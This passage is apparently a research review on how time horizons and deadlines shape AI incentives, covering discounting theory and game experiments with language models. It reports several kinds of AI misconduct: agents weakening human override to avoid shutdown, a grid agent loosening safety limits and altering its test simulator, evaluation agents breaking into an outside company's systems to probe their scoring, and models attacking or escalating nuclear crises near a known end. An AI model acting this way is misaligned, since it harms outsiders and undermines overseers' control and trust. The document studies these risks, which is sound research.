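An agent is time-inconsistent if it makes a plan, learns nothing new, and later prefers to do something else. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of an agent that can collect a reward once, where the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on. If the agent always considers only the current step and the next, it decides on the first step to wait and collect 2/3. On the second step it decides to wait again for 3/4, and it keeps postponing in this way, so it never collects the reward.

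The same agent would collect the reward on its last step if it had a fixed deadline. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would collect a reward of 3/4 on the third step, because the later increases are too small to justify the delay.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if the weights it gives to the remaining dates keep the same proportions as time passes. A fixed deadline at the end of day ten meets this condition because day ten counts and day eleven does not, whichever morning the agent plans on. A ten-day receding horizon fails it because day eleven has no weight on the first morning and full weight on the second.

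If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting, which uses the same d for every step of delay, is consistent. *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) reaches the same general conclusion for agents that act continuously. People often behave differently. Lattimore and Hutter cite a finding that many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

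Lamont and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation. At each step, their agent could take a reward of 4 or begin a six-step sequence that ended in a reward of 1,000. With geometric discounting, it kept to its previous plan at every setting they tried. They also tested hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience that places extra weight on the immediate future. At one setting, the agent planned at every step to take 4 now and start the long sequence next. It did this 200 times in a row and earned 792, compared with 33,000 for an agent that always completed the sequence.

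The same weakness protects the sawmill from a workshop with a receding horizon. But the protection is fragile, because an intelligent agent might notice that it never carries out its plans. Lattimore and Hutter analyse such an agent as a series of players, one for each step, each choosing the best action given what the later players will do. In this analysis, the agent that used to wait for ever collects its reward on the first or second step.

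The workshop changes in a similar way if it looks two days ahead. Seizing the property today is worth 10. Trading today is worth 13 if the workshop expects to seize the property tomorrow, but only 6 if it expects to go on trading. Once it realises that it would otherwise keep postponing the seizure, it seizes the property by the second day. A workshop that looks three days ahead does so by the third day, since three days of trade are worth only 9. With a horizon of four days or more, trade is worth at least 12, so even a workshop that foresees its own delays leaves the mill alone.

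A workshop that looks ten days ahead could still become dangerous if it could commit itself to a plan. Suppose it can hire a wrecking crew today, under an order nobody can cancel, to clear out the mill on day ten. The workshop values that plan at 37 and ten days of trade at 30, so it would pay up to 7 to make the order irrevocable. Only a workshop that foresees that it would otherwise delay has a reason to pay this, because a naive one expects to follow its plan anyway.

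Designers can avoid most of this by combining a long receding horizon with geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little by changing its plans. An agent with d = 0.9 that looks 100 steps ahead leaves out less than 0.003% of the total weight, so it can lose very little. It also has nearly the same reasons to attack a rival as an agent that looks ahead without limit.

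### Whether any form of goal avoids catastrophe

Changing when rewards count does not correct an objective that rewards the wrong thing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that pursue a fixed objective which scores outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. It asks how much information about human preferences the objective must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. None of the paper's conditions concerns how long the agent operates, and an outcome may be a record of events that ends on a set date.

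Marklund and colleagues' lower bound on the information an objective must contain is the product of two factors. The first is 1/a, where a is a capable agent's best average chance of achieving any particular outcome it aims for. When a is small, the objective must rank many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible. The second factor grows as good outcomes become rarer among those that an agent with an arbitrary goal would produce. If the objective contains less information than the bound requires, the agent's expected performance falls below the safety threshold, which they set no higher than what people could expect from an agent that knew nothing.

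One example is a software agent that manages a power grid and tries to reduce the number of recorded outages. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator that tests its code. These changes could cause a severe blackout. The same could happen if the operator counted only this month's outages, and that deadline would also give the agent no reason to avoid a blackout next month.

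The bound can be small. If a is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the results of arbitrary goals have a value of 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The case for catastrophe depends on the bound being far larger in real environments. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the information required could still be enormous.

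A short deadline could still help by limiting what the agent has time to do. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an agent given an objective with even a little information can produce better results than an uninformed agent if designers limit how hard it optimises that objective. They leave open whether their conclusion applies to models that stop learning before people use them, since such models may not be pursuing a fixed objective.

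Time plays a more direct role in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), which argues that human power to override an AI lowers the expected success of almost any goal the AI might have. The argument covers only goals that require the AI to keep operating for some period. It excludes goals that the AI can hand over to someone else or complete by starting a process that no longer needs it. For example, the argument would not apply to the table-making agent if the agent could order all ten tables from another joiner on the first morning.

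For goals that the argument covers, a longer task gives an AI a stronger incentive to weaken human control. At a 1% daily risk of shutdown, a one-day task fails 1% of the time, a ten-day task 9.6% and a hundred-day task 63%. In Clark's model, an attempt to weaken human control is not worthwhile if the expected loss from human intervention is smaller than the value the attempt sacrifices divided by its chance of success. If an attempt sacrifices 5% of the goal's value and succeeds 80% of the time, that limit is 6.25%, so an AI would accept oversight for any task of up to six days. Clark also cites Thornley's theorems on shutdown, in which patient agents will give up more to control whether people press the off-switch.

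The conclusion depends on two further conditions. First, the AI must believe that overseers never correct its mistakes, because an agent that expects the owner to notice a badly made table has a reason to keep the owner in charge. Second, removing people must serve the AI's goal better than the alternatives. The AI could also comply, make itself indispensable or persuade the overseers not to intervene, and each of these may hinder its goal less than losing the electricity and equipment that people provide.

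### Whether fixed goals end in inaction

An older argument reaches almost the opposite conclusion about designed superintelligences. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, considers a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle. It scores 100 for a solution, minus 1 for each move, so the best solution, which takes two moves, scores 98. If the program could rewrite its scoring rule to return infinity for every state of the puzzle, it would score higher without moving a tile. Menezes argues that any designed superintelligence will eventually find a way to do this and then become inert, because no human safeguard could permanently prevent it from changing the rule.

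If this were right, the differences between deadlines, averages and single targets would eventually disappear. But it assumes the agent wants a high score from whatever rule it has. Bostrom's agents instead judge a change to their goals by the goals they have now. An agent that wants ten tables can see that rewriting its goal would produce no tables, so it has a reason to protect the goal. Which description fits a real system depends on what its training has led it to pursue.

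Even on Menezes's account, a system becomes inactive only after it can defeat the protection around its scoring rule. Until then, a system more capable than people still poses the ordinary dangers of misdirected goals. Better protection extends this period and gives the system more time to start an evolutionary process, in which Menezes expects the drive to survive to override every other concern.

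## How AI models behave when they know the end is near

Researchers have begun to test these arguments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe a game to the model in words, tell it how long the game will last and record its choices. If the unravelling argument describes these models, a model that is told when the game will end should defect from the first round, even if it cooperates when it isn't told. A model that follows only the first step of the argument would defect only in the last round. Experiments have found both patterns, as well as models that cooperate to the end and models that hardly ever cooperate.

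### Ten known rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Pal and colleagues tested five models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the workshop's trade with the sawmill. They called the two choices L and R to avoid the game's usual language. Each model played the other four and a copy of itself, for 15 pairings. In one version, the researchers told the models that the game would last at least ten rounds. In the other, they said it would last exactly ten.

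When the games had no known end, every model cooperated in every round. When the models knew which round was the last, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still cooperated in every round, even with GPT-5 as their partner. GPT-5 cooperated until the last round of each of these games, then defected.

The four cooperative models each gave up 2 points in round ten that they could have taken without any risk, which shows that a known end is not enough to make a model betray its partner. This result doesn't refute the unravelling argument, which applies only to players who take such gains.

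GPT-5 took the gain from defecting in round ten but did not defect earlier. Against the other four models it had no reason to, because they kept cooperating, so waiting until round ten earned it 32 points. Against its own copy, it would have gained 2 points by defecting in round nine, since the copy was going to defect in round ten anyway, but both copies still cooperated until the last round. The evidence is thin because it comes from so few pairings.

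In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and always told them the number of rounds. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three in which players pay into a common pot. The table shows how often six of the models cooperated in these games.

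| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 games in round nine and 41 of 72 in round ten, so the approaching end made no visible difference. Affonso tested this model only against fixed scripts, some of which always defect. Across all rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. Many of its defections in the last two rounds therefore probably came in games where the script was defecting.

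Affonso suggests that training may have led this model to value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that the model may not apply backward induction to such choices. The unravelling argument would fail at its first step under either explanation. The second explanation implies less lasting protection, because a model that doesn't do the calculation could start doing it after further training.

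Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round nine and in none in round ten. Its rate in round nine was the same as in round eight, so defection did not spread to earlier rounds. Affonso compares this to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a calculating player cooperates until shortly before the end. But Gemini 3 Pro played only against scripts, which cannot foresee a betrayal and defect first. Against tit-for-tat, the best possible play is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. The result fits the first step of backward induction, defecting in the last round, but does not show whether the model would take the second step, defecting one round earlier, against a partner that could also look ahead.

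GPT-5 Nano behaved as the full unravelling argument predicts, defecting almost every time from the first round. But Affonso never tested it with an unknown end, so the known end may not be why it defected. It cooperated after only 2% of its opponents' cooperative moves, which suggests a fixed tendency to defect. Constant defection also scores poorly against some opponents. With the workshop's payoffs, a player that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 14 points in ten rounds, when it could have earned 32.

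Affonso ran the most capable models only once on each combination of game and script, so the figures for individual models are imprecise. Cooperation also changed sharply between versions. It fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Testing one version of a model therefore gives a developer weak evidence about how the next will behave near a known end.

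### When an attack ends the game

In these games, a defector has to face its partner again unless it defects in the last round. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a game closer to the seizure of the sawmill, because the first attack ends all dealings. In each period, two copies of a model choose whether to attack or do nothing. The outcomes for a player, from best to worst, are attacking while the other does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

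Every game stopped after ten periods if nobody had attacked. In one condition the models knew this, and in the other they knew only that the number of periods was unknown. The conditions were otherwise identical. Chupilkin ran 20 games in each condition with each of four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

All 80 games ended in an attack when the models knew when the game would end, compared with 52 of 80 when they didn't. Sonnet changed most, from no attacks in 20 games to an attack in every game. In 60 of the 80 games with a known end, the attack came in the first period, and the players kept the peace until the tenth in only one. In some of their written reasoning, the models worked back from the tenth period to the first and concluded that they should attack at once.

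This is the strongest experimental support for the view that a known end is dangerous, because the attacks came early as well as at the end. The effect is clearest for Sonnet. The other models often attacked even without a known end, and 51 of the 52 attacks in that condition came in the first period.

The models' reasoning was less sound than it looked, though. Chupilkin ranked the four outcomes but did not give them numbers, and if payoffs add up across periods, the ranking alone does not determine whether an early attack is best. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 5, a peaceful period 3, mutual attack 1 and being attacked 0. If both players are going to attack in period ten, a player in period nine can get 5 by attacking or at most 3 + 1 = 4 by waiting, so it attacks, and the same reasoning applies in every earlier period. If a surprise attack is worth only 3.5, the ranking is unchanged,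 but waiting is better as long as the other player also waits, so peace through period nine is an equilibrium.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, the ranking of the payoffs is enough to make cooperation unravel from the last round back to the first. A model that applied this familiar result to Chupilkin's game without checking whether it still held would attack in the first period. Its reasoning would be mistaken, but the attack would harm the victim just as much.

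These results contrast sharply with Pal and colleagues'. A Claude Sonnet model and GPT-5 took part in both experiments, and neither defected before round ten in the prisoner's dilemma. One likely reason for the difference is that a player can respond to a betrayal only if it is still in the game. The instructions also differed. Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter without explanation, while Chupilkin asked the models to write down their reasoning, which may have prompted them to think about the end. The word "attack" may also have suggested a different kind of situation than the letters L and R.

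In games where the end was unknown, letting the models send each other non-binding public messages reduced the share that ended in an attack from 65% to 42.5%. Chupilkin did not test whether messages would also help when both sides knew which period would be the last.

### When chance decides the end

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which they told models the chance that each round would be the last instead of a fixed number of rounds. This chance was 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament. The payoffs again matched the workshop's, so the grim strategy can sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is at least 50%. That condition holds in the first two settings, where the chance is 90% and 75%, but not in the third, where it is 25%.

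Each tournament had five phases. In most of them, 24 players, including language models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, played one another. Strategies that scored well received more copies in the next phase, and those that scored badly could die out. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions and exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models remained cooperative even when this greatly lowered their scores, and in one tournament Gemini eliminated nearly every rival, including the OpenAI model.

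The models also wrote a short rationale for each move, nearly 32,000 in all. In many of them, the models discuss how long the match is likely to last. In one, Gemini noted a 25% chance of the match ending after each round and concluded that it should maximise its points in the short term. The horizon alone does not justify this, because such a match lasts three more rounds on average and cooperation can still earn more points in the long run. Gemini also mentioned a better reason to defect, which was that its opponent had already defected twice in three moves. The rationales show that the models can consider the horizon, but not that they weigh it correctly.

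Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once and used small models that are now several generations old. Pal and colleagues found mixed results with somewhat newer models. When they raised the chance of the game ending from 1% to 50% per round, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 did not change their strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro became less willing to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation. GPT-5 became less willing to cooperate after it had exploited its partner or after both had defected. Both changes were in the direction the theory predicts, but neither model settled on an equilibrium strategy.

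A long future should make no difference if nobody can find out how a player has behaved. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to help another, but the two never meet again. If third parties cannot see what a player did, self-interested players never help, even if the game has no end. In that version, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.1's chat model never helped, while GPT-4o Mini helped 36% of the time.

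Zhu and colleagues then let the recipients tell everyone how their partners had treated them, so that partners could benefit from a good reputation. Models built for reasoning tended to cooperate only when a reputation made it worthwhile, while some chat models cooperated regardless. If this pattern holds for future models, better reasoning would make their cooperation depend more on future consequences, so knowing the end is near would reduce it more.

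### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models received only descriptions of them. The first actual use of nuclear weapons scored 450, and a threat of all-out nuclear strikes scored 850. A side could win outright or be ahead when time ran out.

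Of the 21 games, 9 were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The table leaves out the games between copies.

| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

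GPT-5.2 changed the most. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline. Its opponent had expected it to stay below the nuclear threshold. Its long record of restraint was a poor predictor of how it would act at the end, as with the workshop that trades for 999 days before seizing the mill's property.

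Claude Sonnet 4 did worse in games with a known end, although its own behaviour changed little, with a median peak escalation of about 850 in both conditions. It had won the open-ended games by escalating further than its opponents would, and it lost that advantage when GPT-5.2 became willing to do the same. Someone who saw only the open-ended games would have judged Claude the more dangerous of the two models.

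The reason for GPT-5.2's change also differs from the one in the unravelling argument, where the workshop betrays the sawmill because it has no later trade to lose. In the crisis games, a deadline made a losing position final, so a side that was behind had little to lose by gambling. Two games ended exactly at the deadline with decisive nuclear strikes. But half of the deadline games ended more than two turns before the deadline, so last-minute gambles cannot explain all of the results.

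Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. For example, scenarios about a regime's survival had deadlines, while those about a rising power did not. The story may therefore have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the story from that of the deadline, but thinks the deadline is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

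Accidents also raised some of the scores. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate technical failures and miscommunication. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident, after choosing actions scored at 725 and 950. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. Accidents probably don't explain the whole difference between the conditions, because open-ended games lasted about twice as long on average, so they had more chances for accidents.

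The rise in GPT-5.2's win rate from 0% to 75% is based on only twelve games. If deadlines had no effect and the games were independent, all six of its wins would still fall in the deadline games about 3% of the time. The experiment is a good reason to test models both with and without deadlines, but it does not establish how much a deadline matters.

### A limited task that harmed an outsider

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) analyses the published record. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents harmed an outsider despite having fixed tasks and limited budgets, though many ran for days.

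The agents' apparent motive was also limited to the task. They could already produce correct answers, but many believed that the scoring system would check their methods and reject answers found the wrong way. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about the scoring system or access to it. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's system did not check how answers were found.

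The harm required no plans for the distant future, as with the faked user reports in Christiano's argument. However, the incident does not show what effect the horizon had, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks with an open-ended future. With such a future, they might have held back to protect a longer relationship, or had more reason to attack. Graber explains the attack mainly by what the agents believed about scoring. In Graber's model, no agent attacks unless the agents are confident enough that the system checks their methods. The confidence required depends on how risky attacking seems and how much attackers could alter the record, but not on how much time an agent has left.

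### Planning, habit and the wording of the prompt

A model that defects in the tenth and final round may have worked out that nothing comes after it, or it may have learned to associate a final round with defection. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the stakes while keeping the round number the same. Huynh, Pham and colleagues did this with five recent models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026).

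In their game, six players start with 40 units each. Every round, each player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund is below its 120-unit target after the tenth round, all players lose their remaining savings with a known probability. An equal share of the target is 2 units per player per round.

In groups of six, copies of Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 units a round for nine rounds, then almost all paid nothing in the tenth. The groups reached the target in only 2% of games, although every group would have succeeded if its members had repeated their ninth-round payments. Qwen3 withheld its payment as often when the group needed it as when the others' equal shares would have been enough, so although this resembles last-round betrayal, the model may not have been counting on the others to pay.

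Withholding the last payment was a costly mistake when the risk of loss was high. A player that has paid 2 units nine times has 22 left. If the other five pay and the risk is 90%, paying the last 2 leaves the player with 20 for certain, while withholding it leaves an average of 2.2. Qwen3 still withheld its last payment when it played with five scripted players that always paid 2, and the group missed the target in almost every game. GPT-5.6 Luna also skipped some last-round payments, but mostly when the group did not need them, which is closer to planning.

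Qwen3's behavior also depended on the wording of the instructions. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at equal shares, it contributed almost 35 units per game instead of about 18, and its groups reached the target. This small change removed a failure that had looked like a response to knowing when the game would end.

Cooperative behaviour can be just as shallow. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each paid about 20 units even when the risk of loss was zero and payments helped nobody. When told, in otherwise neutral wording, that only their own final payoff mattered, they paid almost nothing at zero risk. At positive risks, they still paid about the same amount whether the risk was low or high, although they mostly identified the more profitable choice when asked separately. A model can therefore identify the more profitable choice without making it, so asking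 it how it would behave near the end is not an adequate test.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the older Qwen 2.5 models in a game where players pay into a common pot. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known length, but they did not reduce their payments in the last round, even when Teo pointed out that it was the last. A player that planned backwards from the end would have started by cutting its payment in that round. Teo concludes that the models associate each kind of horizon with a general level of cooperation.

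Telling a model what goal to pursue can affect its behavior more than telling it when the game will end. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to a prompt for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost every time. Without that sentence, they had been cooperative in a game with the same payoffs and no known end. An operator could therefore cause defection by accident with a similar instruction, even though a known end alone did not cause it.

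It also matters whether researchers tell the agents how long a game will last. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that did not know whether a game had one round or many seemed to switch at random between short-sighted and long-term play. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own first version, which treated cooperation through all 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma as a departure from backward induction. The models had seen only the number of the current round, not the total, so they had no known last round to reason back from.

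A better test of planning would change the payoffs enough to change the right choice, but keep the wording almost the same. Researchers could repeat Chupilkin's attack game with a surprise attack worth 5 in some games and 3.5 in others, against an opponent that reliably waits until the last period. A model that had only learned the standard argument would attack in the first period of both versions, while one that worked through the 3.5 version would wait there until at least the second-to-last period.

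Even that test would vary only how long the game lasts, not how far ahead the model's own goals extend, which is closer to what training methods such as MONA try to limit. A model with goals beyond the test might cooperate even in round ten, the last round, because good behaviour there would earn it more trust and freedom later.
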